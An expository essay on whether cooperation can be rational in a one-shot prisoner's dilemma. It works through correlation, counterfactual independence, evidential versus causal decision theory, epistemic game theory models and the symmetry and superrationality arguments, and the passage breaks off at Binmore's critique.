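# Correlated choice and transparency in the prisoner's dilemma: when can cooperation be rational?

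## The prisoner's dilemma and the assumption that choices are independent

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The name comes from a story about two accomplices in separate cells who must each decide whether to confess, which corresponds to defecting, or keep silent, which corresponds to cooperating.

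Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood introduced the game at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. Roth (1993) recounts in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they had two people play a version of it a hundred times for pennies that month, to see whether players settle on the outcome that game theory predicts. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

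The standard view is that a rational player defects in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This conclusion comes from comparing the player's options while holding the other player's choice fixed. Defenders of cooperation often begin by questioning whether the player is entitled to hold it fixed.

### The case for defecting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a gentler story than the one about prisoners. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one; Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Each must either hand over a cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Suppose each values the cap already in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. If they swap, each ends up with 2. If both keep their caps, each has 1. If Rose keeps hers while Bill hands his over, she has both caps, worth 3, and he has nothing. With Rose's payoff first in each cell, the game is:

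| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Rose defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The economist Giacomo Bonanno uses the same four numbers in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The reward for mutual cooperation is called R, the punishment for mutual defection P, the temptation to defect on a cooperator T, and the payoff of the exploited cooperator (the "sucker") S. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Some authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other; here R is 2 and the average is 1.5. Conveniently, cooperating in the running game always lowers the player's own payoff by exactly 1 and raises the other's by exactly 2, whereas in some prisoner's dilemmas these amounts depend on what the other player does.

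The argument for defecting runs as follows, from Rose's side:

1. Bill will either cooperate or defect.
2. If he cooperates, Rose gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.
3. If he defects, Rose gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
4. So Rose gets 1 more by defecting, whatever Bill does.
5. So Rose should defect.

One option *dominates* another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defecting dominates cooperating, and Rose can work this out from her own payoffs, without knowing Bill's payoffs or whether he is rational. Bill can reason the same way, so they both defect and get 1 each.

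Two other standard concepts also lead to defection. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one here, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone rises from 2 to 3. The *maximin payoff* is the most a player can guarantee whatever the other does. Cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so the maximin payoff is 1. Maximin is a cautious rule, better suited to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss than to this one, where Bill may be quite happy to see Rose do well. Still, 1 is a useful floor, because a player can't be expected to consent to an arrangement that leaves them with less.

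Steps 2 and 3 each compare two cells in the same column of the table, and nobody disputes the arithmetic. Any problem lies in the move from step 4 to step 5. Rose can justify a choice by saying it is better "whatever Bill does" only if her choice makes no difference to which column she is in.

Sometimes that assumption is plainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass an exam, and also if she is going to fail, so she should not study. Her reasoning has the same form as Rose's, and it goes wrong because studying raises the chance of passing. The usual remedy, given in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, is to require that the columns of the table be independent of the acts. But "independent" could mean at least three different things.

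### Three meanings of "independent"

Rose's and Bill's choices are *causally* independent if neither choice causally influences the other. They are *counterfactually* independent if, had either person chosen differently, the other would still have made the same choice. They are *probabilistically* independent if learning what one person chose would not change the probability of the other's choice.

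The dominance argument, as people ordinarily intend it, requires counterfactual independence. Rose compares how she would fare if she cooperated with how she would fare if she defected, and she assumes that Bill's choice would be the same in both cases. Her reason for assuming this is usually causal. Bill is in another room and cannot see her, and nothing she does can affect his choice.

Causal independence is close to counterfactual independence but does not guarantee it, because a counterfactual can hold without causation. David Lewis, who tried to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals, had to restrict his theory because of such cases. For example, if you had not typed the letters L-e-w, you would not have typed the word "Lewis", but typing those letters was part of typing the word, not a cause of it. Lewis's treatment of counterfactuals produces other such cases, which the philosopher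 Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in connection with decision theory. Lewis held the past fixed, but not the laws of nature, when he asked what would have happened. So in a deterministic world, if Rose had chosen otherwise, the actual laws would have failed somewhere, but it would be odd to say that she caused them to fail.

For two separate choices in two separate rooms the causal and the counterfactual notions usually agree, and most writers let them travel together. The gap is wide enough, though, that Brian Hedden has proposed renaming causal decision theory "counterfactual decision theory". (J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the new name unnecessary.)

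Probabilistic independence is another matter, since it can fail while the other two hold. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, and nobody thinks that the barometer brings the storm on. A drop in air pressure produces both. Hans Reichenbach turned this observation into a principle in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. If two events A and B occur together more often than chance would have them, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event Z causes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), Z must meet four conditions:

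- p(A and B | Z) = p(A | Z) × p(B | Z)
- p(A and B | not Z) = p(A | not Z) × p(B | not Z)
- p(A | Z) > p(A | not Z)
- p(B | Z) > p(B | not Z)

The last two express that Z makes each event likelier. The first two express that Z *screens off* A from B: once you know whether Z happened, learning about A tells you nothing more about B. Together the four imply the correlation. The probability that A and B both occur exceeds p(A) × p(B) by

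p(Z) × p(not Z) × [p(A | Z) − p(A | not Z)] × [p(B | Z) − p(B | not Z)],

and every factor in that product is positive.

Reichenbach's illustration is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady often eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted one night in ten. On those nights each of them falls ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights with probability 0.1. Each is then ill 17 per cent of the time. If the illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent.

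The same example works with cooperation in place of illness and, in place of the food, something that Rose and Bill share, such as a teacher who taught them both about games. With the same numbers, the probability that Bill cooperates is 0.43 given that Rose does and 0.12 given that she does not, even though neither influences the other. Their choices are causally independent but probabilistically dependent, so causal independence does not entail probabilistic independence.

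Philosophers dispute whether Reichenbach's principle is always true. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8, by genuine chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Starting the process is a common cause of both, but it does not screen one off from the other. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. Cases like this threaten the inference from a correlation to a common cause that screens it off. The prisoner's dilemma requires only the reverse inference, from a common cause of the right kind to a correlation, which these cases do not threaten.

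Suppose Rose already knows that she and Bill had the same teacher, and that this is the only thing linking their choices. Knowing this screens off his choice from hers, so she learns nothing more about his choice from her own. The correlation that matters to her is the one that remains after she accounts for everything she knows, and it may be much smaller than the one an outside observer would measure.

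### Two ways to compute an expected payoff

When a player is unsure what the other will do, the usual advice is to weigh each payoff by its probability and choose the act with the highest total. But which probability? Write C₁ and D₁ for Rose's two choices and C₂ and D₂ for Bill's. *Conditional expected utility* uses the probability of Bill's choice given Rose's:

V(C₁) = p(C₂ | C₁) × R + p(D₂ | C₁) × S

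V(D₁) = p(C₂ | D₁) × T + p(D₂ | D₁) × P

*Causal expected utility* replaces these with the probabilities of counterfactuals. Writing C₁ > C₂ for "if Rose were to cooperate, Bill would cooperate":

U(C₁) = p(C₁ > C₂) × R + p(C₁ > D₂) × S

U(D₁) = p(D₁ > C₂) × T + p(D₁ > D₂) × P

If Rose is sure that Bill's choice would be the same either way, p(C₁ > C₂) and p(D₁ > C₂) both equal p(C₂), which simplifies the formulas. Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal version in a letter to Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978, describing V as a measure of an act's value as news and U as a measure of how effectively the act gets the agent what they want. Evidential decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximizes V, while causal decision theorists hold that a rational agent maximizes U.

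In the running game V(C₁) comes to 2 × p(C₂ | C₁), and V(D₁) to 1 + 2 × p(C₂ | D₁). Cooperating therefore has the higher conditional expected utility exactly when

p(C₂ | C₁) − p(C₂ | D₁) > ½.

The theatre troupe's numbers fall short of this, with a difference of about 0.31. Rose expects 0.86 from cooperating and 1.23 from defecting, so a real correlation can still be too weak to make cooperating the better choice. A stronger common cause might be present half the time and make each player cooperate with probability 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent. If Rose does not know whether it is present, p(C₂ | C₁) is 0.82 and p(C₂ | D₁) is 0.18. She then expects 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting.

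The causal calculation for the same case uses p(C₂) = 0.5 in both lines and gives 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. No correlation would change that gap as long as Rose is sure that her choice would make no difference to Bill's. If the choices are also probabilistically independent, V and U coincide and everyone agrees that she should defect. The disagreement arises only when the choices are counterfactually but not probabilistically independent, and the standard example is a game between two people who think exactly alike.

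### Correlation with a choice, and correlation with a belief

So far, Rose's choice has carried information about Bill's because the two are alike in some way, but it can also do so when they are not alike.

Suppose Bill has nothing in common with Rose but is a good judge of her. Before choosing, he forms a belief about whether she will hand over her cap, and he hands over his only if he expects her to do the same. Her choice is then correlated with his belief about it, and through that belief with his own choice. If he judges her correctly nine times in ten, whichever way she chooses, p(C₂ | C₁) is 0.9 and p(C₂ | D₁) is 0.1. For Rose, cooperating has a conditional expected utility of 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

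This route requires Bill both to judge Rose accurately and to act on his judgement. Let *a* be the probability that he judges her correctly, and let *r* be the amount by which expecting her to cooperate raises his own probability of cooperating. If her choice bears on his only through his judgement, his probability of cooperating is (2*a* − 1) × *r* higher if she cooperates than if she defects. In the running game, this difference has to exceed ½ for cooperation to be her better choice by the conditional reckoning. In the example, *a* was 0.9 and *r* was 1, so the difference was 0.8. If Bill instead cooperates only half the time when he expects her to cooperate, and never when he expects her to defect, *r* falls to 0.5 and the difference to 0.4. Rose then does better to defect, even by the conditional reckoning.

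When *r* is zero, even perfect insight does not make cooperation rational. David Hume described such a case long before game theory existed. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer who chooses second knows for certain whether the first has helped him. But with the running game's payoffs, refusing gets him 3 instead of 2 if he has had help and 1 instead of 0 if he has not, so he refuses either way. The first farmer foresees this and does not help, and both lose their harvests.

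The two routes look identical in the conditional formula because each appears only as a gap between p(C₂ | C₁) and p(C₂ | D₁), but they differ in what sustains the gap. Likeness can sustain it even if Bill has no idea who Rose is and responds to nothing. For the second route, Bill must be able to read Rose and care about what he reads. Game theorists and philosophers call players *opaque* if others cannot detect their intentions or dispositions, *transparent* if others detect them with certainty, and *translucent* if others may detect them. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but we often predict one another successfully, and firms or governments that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read than individuals.

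Causal decision theory also treats the second route differently. If Bill has made up his mind about Rose before she acts, her act cannot cause his belief, just as it cannot cause a shared upbringing. But her character or her earlier plans can cause his belief. A causal decision theorist may therefore grant that Rose would have benefited from becoming a visibly cooperative person, and still hold that she should keep her cap when the time comes to choose.

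### Why altruism is a different matter

An obvious reason for Rose to cooperate is that she cares about Bill. This changes the game she is playing. Suppose she counts each unit of Bill's payoff as worth *k* units of her own. Her four payoffs become:

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2 + 2*k* | 3*k* |
| Rose defects | 3 | 1 + *k* |

Whichever column Bill chooses, Rose does better by cooperating than by defecting exactly when *k* is greater than ½. Above that value, the dominance argument favours cooperation, so Rose no longer faces a dilemma even if she treats Bill's choice as fixed. Below it, she still faces one, though her gain from defecting has shrunk from 1 to 1 − 2*k*.

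The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are supposed to represent everything the players care about, including their concern for each other, so saying that kind people cooperate does not solve the puzzle. If the payoffs still follow the order T > R > P > S once that concern is included, kind players face the same dilemma. Two charities devoted to different causes can face it just as two thieves can. Correlation between the players' choices does not change the payoffs. It changes the probability that Rose should assign to each of the other player's choices given her own, though a causal decision theorist would consider that change irrelevant to her decision.

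The two reasons can nevertheless work together. Let *d* be the difference p(C₂ | C₁) − p(C₂ | D₁). A Rose who maximizes conditional expected utility and gives Bill's payoff the weight *k* should cooperate when

2*k* + (2 − *k*) × *d* > 1.

The first term is the value she places on the 2 that Bill gains from her cooperation. The second reflects that Bill is more likely to cooperate if she does, and his cooperation gains her 2 and loses him 1. When *k* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.35, neither her concern for Bill nor the correlation would be enough alone, but together they add up to 1.03, slightly more than the 1 she gives up by cooperating.

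## How independence enters the definition of a rational choice

Suppose Rose explains her choice: "If I cooperate, Bill will cooperate, and if I defect, Bill will defect. So cooperating gets me 2 and defecting gets me 1, and I have decided to cooperate." Her arithmetic is correct, so any mistake must be in what she believes about Bill.

Bonanno considers a player, Rose, who reasons this way, and asks which principle of rationality she violates. He starts from a minimal definition, under which a choice is rational if it is optimal given the person's preferences and beliefs. In 2011, some followers of a radio preacher sold their homes and spent the money publicising his prediction that God would take the faithful up to heaven on 21 May. They acted rationally by this definition, because they believed him and wanted to be among the faithful. Rose's choice is also rational by this definition,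 so a critic who wants to fault her needs a stronger one that also excludes certain beliefs.

Some writers have defended Rose's belief by pointing to the symmetry of the game, and others by supposing that the players are identical in some respect, as twins might be. Judging these defences is easier once we know exactly what she means by "Bill will defect if I do".

### A model in which cooperation is optimal

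Game theorists represent players' beliefs with a set of *states*. Each state specifies what both players choose and which states each of them considers possible. Write σ₁(ω) and σ₂(ω) for the choices of Rose and Bill in state ω, and B₁(ω) for the set of states that Rose considers possible in ω. She believes something at ω if it is true in every state in B₁(ω). Her beliefs may be false, since B₁(ω) need not contain ω. "Choosing" here means having irrevocably made up one's mind. In the usual models, Rose is always certain of her own choice, so it is the same in every state in B₁(ω).

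These ingredients specify what Rose believes, but not whether her choice is optimal. To judge that, she has to compare it with what would happen if she chose otherwise, but she doesn't choose otherwise in any state she considers possible.

The definition still needs a *selection function*, which comes from Stalnaker's and Lewis's work on conditionals. It takes a state and a supposition and returns the closest states in which the supposition is true. "If Rose were to defect, Bill would defect" is true at a state if Bill defects in all the closest states where Rose defects.

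Logic alone does not settle which states are closest. Suppose Rose is going to a café because she believes Bill will be there. If she were going to the library instead, she might still believe that Bill would be at the café, and so be acting foolishly. Or she might still be acting sensibly, which would require her to believe that Bill would be at the library. Her belief and her good sense cannot both stay the same. Bonanno illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because if so many level-headed people jumped at once, the most likely explanation would be that the bridge was on fire.

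Whether Rose is rational depends on the states she would consider possible under each supposition, which may differ from what would really happen. Suppose Rose wants hot water and doesn't know that someone has swapped the labels on two taps. Turning the tap marked "cold" would in fact give her hot water, but she is not irrational to turn the one marked "hot". Let f₁(ω, E) be the set of states that Rose, at ω, considers possible on the supposition that E is true.

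Bonanno's model of Rose's reasoning needs only two states:

| | State α | State β |
|---|---|---|
| Rose's choice | cooperate | defect |
| Bill's choice | cooperate | defect |
| What Rose considers possible | α | β |
| What she considers possible, supposing she cooperates | α | α |
| What she considers possible, supposing she defects | β | β |

At α Rose cooperates and expects 2. Supposing that she defects takes her to β, where Bill defects too and she gets 1. Cooperating is therefore optimal given her beliefs. (At β she defects and expects 1, though she believes that cooperating would have brought her 2, so there she is making a mistake by her own lights.)

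Theories of belief revision place some limits on f₁. If Rose supposes something that is true in at least one state, she must be left with at least one state. If the supposition is compatible with what she already believes, she must keep every state she considered possible where the supposition is true. If she then narrows a supposition and some of the old states still fit, she must not add new ones. The two-state model obeys these rules. The rules require her beliefs to be coherent, but they don't concern Bill or what he would do if she defected.

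### The independence condition

To rule out Rose's belief, then, a critic has to add a condition about its content. Bonanno states the one that critics have in mind roughly as follows. Whatever choices of Bill's Rose considers possible, she must go on considering exactly those possible when she supposes that she chooses differently. In symbols, writing [x] for the set of states in which Rose chooses x, the condition is that for every state ω and every choice x,

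{σ₂(ω′) : ω′ ∈ f₁(ω, [x])} = {σ₂(ω′) : ω′ ∈ B₁(ω)}.

At α the right-hand side contains only "cooperate". When x is "defect", the left-hand side contains only "defect", so Rose violates the condition.

A second version puts the condition in causal terms. Replace Rose's own selection function with an objective one, f, which returns the states that really would come about. Rose believes in causal independence if, in every state she considers possible, Bill's choice would stay the same whatever she did. That is, for every ω′ in B₁(ω) and every ω″ in f(ω′, [x]),

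σ₂(ω″) = σ₂(ω′).

Whether Rose chooses rationally depends on what she believes, even if her belief is false. Suppose Bill is a computer that copies Rose's choice. Cooperating would then get her more than defecting. But if she believes that Bill will defect, and would defect whatever she did, she can rationally defect.

Bonanno regards the two conditions as essentially equivalent, with the causal one slightly stronger. The difference matters once Rose assigns probabilities to Bill's choices. Suppose she cooperates and is 90 per cent confident that Bill will cooperate too, but her confidence falls to 10 per cent on the supposition that she defects. She considers both of his choices possible in either case, so she satisfies the first condition as it stands, yet she expects a higher payoff from cooperating. The first condition would exclude her reasoning only if it also required the *probabilities*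 of Bill's choices to stay the same. With that addition, independence makes defecting the rational choice in the running game.

### Aumann's definition and what it leaves out

The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1995 that nobody can discuss decisions without counterfactuals, because a player must consider what others would do if the player acted differently. The definition of rationality that he had published in 1987 nevertheless does without them. In Bonanno's simplified version, Rose's choice at ω is *Aumann-rational* if there is no alternative *s* such that

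π₁(*s*, σ₂(ω′)) > π₁(σ₁(ω), σ₂(ω′)) for every ω′ in B₁(ω),

where π₁ is her payoff. She takes the states she considers possible, leaves Bill's choice in each of them as it is, and changes only her own. At α she believes that Bill cooperates, so she compares 2 with 3 and finds that she should defect. Her belief that he would defect if she did never enters the calculation. Aumann's original definition uses expected payoffs, but it too keeps her beliefs about Bill fixed while varying her choice.

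Hyun Song Shin, whose 1992 paper Bonanno discusses, was one of three economists who made this assumption explicit. He remarked that when game theorists do without explicit counterfactuals, "the assumptions are buried implicitly in the discussion". In his framework, a state describes what a player believes about everyone's choices, including her own. Shin defines the distance between states so that in the closest state where Rose chooses differently, she assigns the same probabilities to Bill's choices. With this measure, a player is rational exactly when she is Aumann-rational, which is unsurprising because the measure already assumes independence.

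Zambrano (2004) evaluates Rose's choice using the beliefs she would have if she made the other choice. For example, take a different game in which two people each either insist or give way. If both give way, they get 2 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose Rose insists and believes that Bill will insist too. Given this belief, she would get 0 by insisting and 1 by giving way, so she is not Aumann-rational. Suppose also that, if she gave way, she would believe that Bill was giving way. Given that second belief, she would get 4 by insisting and only 2 by giving way, so her insistence is rational under Zambrano's definition. The two definitions agree if her beliefs about Bill would be the same whichever choice she made.

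Zambrano's definition still rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It lets Rose's beliefs about Bill change with her choice, but it compares both of her options using a single set of beliefs, and defecting has the higher expected payoff under any such set. Cooperating can have the higher expected payoff only if she evaluates each option using the beliefs she would hold if she chose it.

Oliver Board's definition, published in 2006, allows this. A player is *causally rational*, in his sense, if she does not believe that some other choice would bring her a higher expected payoff. To find out what she believes about defecting, we take each state she considers possible, move to the closest state in which she defects, and see what Bill does there. Bonanno gives an example with four states:

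| State | Rose | Bill | What Rose considers possible | Closest state in which she defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | cooperates | cooperates | β | δ |
| β | cooperates | cooperates | β | γ |
| γ | defects | defects | γ | γ |
| δ | defects | cooperates | δ | δ |

Suppose α is the actual state. If Rose defected, she would be in δ, exploiting Bill and getting 3. But she believes she is in β, and defecting from there would lead to γ, where Bill defects and she gets 1. It is causally rational for her to cooperate, even though her belief about what Bill would do is false.

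Board proved that causal rationality and Aumann rationality coincide if and only if the causal independence condition holds. He imposed the condition on the objective selection function at every state, but acknowledged that the result depends on the players' belief in causal independence. His theorem doesn't settle whether rational players must have that belief, but it shows that anyone who uses Aumann's definition to call Rose's cooperation irrational has already assumed that she must believe in causal independence.

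Much of game theory rests on the same assumption of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015, substantially revised June 2025) surveys research on how players' beliefs about one another affect their choices. One of its basic lemmas is that an option is strictly dominated exactly when no probabilities for the other players' choices would make it a best response. It follows that if all players are rational, all believe that all are rational, and so on without end, they will choose only options that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first round of removal leaves only defection.

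The revised entry states that the lemma requires each player to believe that the others' choices do not depend on her own. To show what can happen without this belief, it describes a prisoner's dilemma in which Ann believes that her choice is transparent to Bob and that he will match it. Cooperating may then be rational for her. The entry then cites later work on players who can partly see one another's intentions, including models by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass.

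### Must a rational player believe in independence?

Those who think so usually appeal to the kind of game Rose is playing, in which each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Harper held that causal independence is part of what the payoff table idealizes. Stalnaker likewise wrote that in such a game one player's choice cannot influence the other's beliefs or actions. On this view, Rose's belief that Bill would defect if she did amounts to believing that her switch would cause his, which the game's set-up rules out.

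This argument uses causal independence to draw a conclusion about what Rose should believe on the supposition that she defects. It therefore also needs the premise that only causal influence could make Bill's choice differ between the supposition that she defects and the supposition that she cooperates. Causal decision theorists defend that premise by distinguishing what Rose is sure will happen from what she could bring about. She may be certain that she and Bill will choose alike, but it is still causally possible for her to defect while he cooperates, and a sensible decision takes that possibility into account.

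The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green challenged this last step in 1999. They added a relation of causal possibility to the usual model, so that one state is possible relative to another if everything that happens in the first is consistent with the laws of nature in the second. They asked whether the laws could make it *necessary* that two players choose alike, even though neither choice influences the other. If so, Rose could not exploit Bill, even though the payoff table includes that outcome.

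Bicchieri and Green suggested that this is possible, by analogy with quantum mechanics. In the thought experiment of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, measurements on two distant particles give perfectly correlated results, although neither measurement seems to act on the other particle. Two players could in principle be linked in a similar way. Bicchieri and Green conceded that this interpretation might be controversial. Their example shows that Rose's belief need not contradict causal independence, but it gives her no reason to think that she and Bill are linked in this way.

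Spohn, whose equilibrium concept allows the players' choices to be correlated, relies on a more ordinary link, a common cause of both choices. One reply comes from the theory of causal networks, in which arrows between variables represent causes. On this view, treating an act as a choice means treating it as an intervention from outside, which cuts every arrow leading into it. A choice then has no causes within the model, so two choices cannot have a common cause, and neither can be evidence about the other. *Dependency Equilibria*, a paper on Spohn's concept, presents this argument and calls it faulty. The argument is vulnerable because a modeller cuts the arrows to work out an act's effects, and doing so does not remove the upbringing or education that led Rose to deliberate as she does.

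Aumann accepted that independent choices can be correlated when a third person predicts them. He imagined two players who both went to business school, perhaps the same one, and a third who does not know what business schools teach. The third player may think the other two are quite likely to act alike, without being able to guess what they will do.

Such a belief can change what it is rational to do. The revised Stanford entry gives an example from Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg. It fits Aumann's story if we imagine that each graduate must either raise or lower a price. The third player, Charles, has three options. The first gives him 3 if Ann raises her price, the second gives him 3 if she lowers it, and the third gives him 2 if Ann and Bob do the same thing. If he is sure that they will do the same thing, and thinks they are equally likely to raise or lower their prices, each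 of the first two options is worth 1.5 to him and the third is worth 2.

If Charles instead treats their choices as independent, the third option is never best. Let *a* be the probability that Ann raises her price and *b* the probability that Bob does. The third option is worth 2*ab* + 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). When *a* is at least ½, this is at most 2*a*, which is less than the 3*a* he expects from betting that Ann will raise. When *a* is below ½, betting that she will lower is better, by the same reasoning. So Charles can rationally choose the third option only if he believes that their choices are correlated.

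Bonanno asks why Rose may not believe about herself and Bill what Charles may believe about Ann and Bob. He concludes that her belief might be implausible or far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational. Her belief does seem consistent, but the comparison with Charles helps her case less than it appears to. Ann, unlike Charles, knows what the school taught, and this knowledge may screen off Bob's choice from hers, just as knowing about a shared teacher did for Rose. Charles also only has to predict what Ann and Bob will do, whereas Rose has to choose, and causal decision theorists object that she treats a prediction as though it were a consequence of her choice.

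Frahm (2015) argues that players can choose their strategies independently only if they are uncertain about one another's strategies. This contradicts the usual assumption that the form of the game guarantees independence, whatever the players know. By distinguishing certainty from uncertainty, Frahm aims to explain cooperation as well as defection.

### Can a player predict her own choice?

In all the models so far, Rose knows her own choice. The Stanford entry distinguishes three stages of a game: before anyone has decided, after the players have decided but before they learn one another's decisions, and after everything is known. Game theorists usually assess rationality at the middle stage. By then Rose knows that she is cooperating, so she can consider defecting only as a counterfactual.

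Several philosophers and economists have argued that agents should not assign probabilities to their own acts at the moment of choice, because someone who already knows what she will choose has nothing left to deliberate about. The philosopher Isaac Levi summed this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In 1977 Spohn made it a principle that a model of a decision must not contain probabilities for the agent's own acts, explicitly or implicitly. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa agreed, but considered the objection that you can surely be confident you will not choose to jump out of the window. He replied that a model should exclude such beliefs only at the moment of choice. You can be confident about tomorrow's choice because you can treat your future self as a different agent. Others, including James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, have criticised the whole view, and the psychologist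 Duncan Luce thought it sometimes reasonable to assign probabilities to one's own choices.

If Levi and his allies are right, Rose should be using different conditionals. Keith DeRose has argued that deliberation should use indicative ones, such as "if I leave the office at four, I will not be stuck in traffic". The subjunctive "if I were to leave at four" suggests that the speaker has more or less ruled out leaving then. Bonanno agrees, and has built models of games with *pre-choice beliefs*, which are a player's beliefs about what would follow from each option, without any prediction of which one she will take. Rose can then have the same beliefs in two states but be rational in only one of them, depending on what she chooses. Bonanno's *Rational play in games* extends this approach to games with several moves, without using counterfactuals.

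The change makes Rose's belief easier to defend. Before she has chosen, she has nothing to switch from, so she need not think, as her critics alleged, that her switch would cause Bill's. She has one belief about what Bill will do if she cooperates and another about what he will do if she defects. Such indicative conditionals do not have to report a causal connection. "If the barometer falls, there will be a storm" makes sense even though the barometer does not cause the storm. Her critics can still insist on independence, which now requires Rose to have the same expectation about Bill's choice whether she cooperates or defects.

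Dropping self-prediction also limits what Rose can believe about Bill. Suppose she gives his cooperation a probability of 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Any overall probability that she gives it then implies a probability for her own choice, since

p(C₁) = [p(C₂) − p(C₂ | D₁)] / [p(C₂ | C₁) − p(C₂ | D₁)].

An overall probability of 0.74, for instance, implies that she is 80 per cent likely to cooperate, and Spohn bans such implicit probabilities. She must therefore either have no overall probability for what Bill will do or believe that his choice is independent of hers. Independence makes the denominator zero, so the overall probability no longer implies a probability for her own choice.

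Neither school of decision theory has to change its verdict as a result. Conditional expected utility requires only the probability that Bill cooperates given that Rose does, and the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Rose can't calculate these by dividing by the probability of her own act, because she doesn't assign it one, but she can take them as basic. (If she were certain of her choice, the calculation would still fail for the act she rejects, which would have probability zero.) A causal decision theorist who holds that Bill's choice would be the same whatever Rose does doesn't need the overall probability that he cooperates, because defecting dominates.

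## Playing against a twin: the evidential and the causal answer

Suppose that Bill is Rose's twin in the way that matters here. He weighs arguments as she does, and in the past they have nearly always reached the same decisions. They sit in separate rooms with their caps. Rose knows that nothing she does can influence him, and also that he will very probably do whatever she does. Evidential decision theorists think that she should hand over her cap, and causal decision theorists that she should keep it. (Real twins cooperate more often than strangers in experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though apparently not because of the arguments that philosophers discuss.)

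### The symmetry argument

The oldest argument for cooperating with someone like oneself relies on shared rationality, so it doesn't require twins. Anatol Rapoport put it forward in 1966 without pressing it very hard, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977 and 1985. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets it out for a game with exactly the running game's payoffs. From Rose's side, it goes roughly like this:

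1. Rose and Bill are both fully rational, and each knows that the other is.
2. They are in the same position, because the game looks the same from both sides.
3. Only one choice is rational for a player in that position.
4. So Rose and Bill will make the same choice.
5. So they will either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.
6. So Rose should cooperate.

Howard compares the players to two good students who work out the same sum and necessarily get the same answer. He also mentions related arguments, including A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved, and that of a citizen who votes in a large election on the grounds that, if she votes, thousands of people who think like her will have voted too. Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes Davis as trying to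 show that cooperation is the rational choice under certain conditions.

The claim that only one choice is rational is not true of all symmetric games. In the game where two people each insist or give way, each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, so two rational people can choose differently without either making a mistake. The claim is safer in a prisoner's dilemma because defecting dominates cooperating, but this is a problem for Rose. Everything up to step 4 is consistent with both players defecting because defecting is rational.

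In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, Douglas Hofstadter proposed a new kind of rationality. *Superrational* players maximize their payoffs, but each assumes that the others are superrational too and that all superrational players facing the same problem will adopt the same strategy. The superrational strategy is therefore the one that works best when everyone adopts it.

The shared strategy may involve chance. Suppose Rose and Bill each cooperate with probability *q*, using separate dice. In the running game each then expects

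2*q*² + 3*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² = 1 + *q*,

which is highest when *q* is 1, so both should simply cooperate. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 5 instead of 3, the total would be 1 + 3*q* − 2*q*², which is highest when *q* is ¾. Superrational players would then defect a quarter of the time and expect 2.125 each, slightly more than they would get by always cooperating.

Chance matters even more in Hofstadter's story of a trillionaire who writes to 20 people. If exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, that person receives a billion dollars; otherwise nobody gets anything. Sending is the dominant choice, but if everyone sends, nobody is paid. Superrational recipients each send with probability 1/20, which gives them about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one telegram arrives.

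Hofstadter's definition applies only among superrational players, so Rose should still defect if she thinks Bill is rational in the ordinary sense. When Hofstadter tried a prisoner's dilemma on 20 of his friends, 14 defected. His definition also assumes that the players face the same problem, though Ghislain Fourny has extended the idea to asymmetric games. But the definition gives Rose no reason to be superrational. The reason has to come from an argument about what Bill's similarity to her implies for her choice.

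### Binmore's charge of fallacy

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument's reasoning the fallacy of the twins. He rebutted it at length in *Playing Fair* (1994) and returned to it in later books. Rose knows that Bill is rational, but one of her two choices is irrational, so she can't assume that he will match her whichever choice she makes. If defecting is rational and she cooperates, she has made a mistake, which gives her no reason to expect Bill to make the same one.

 

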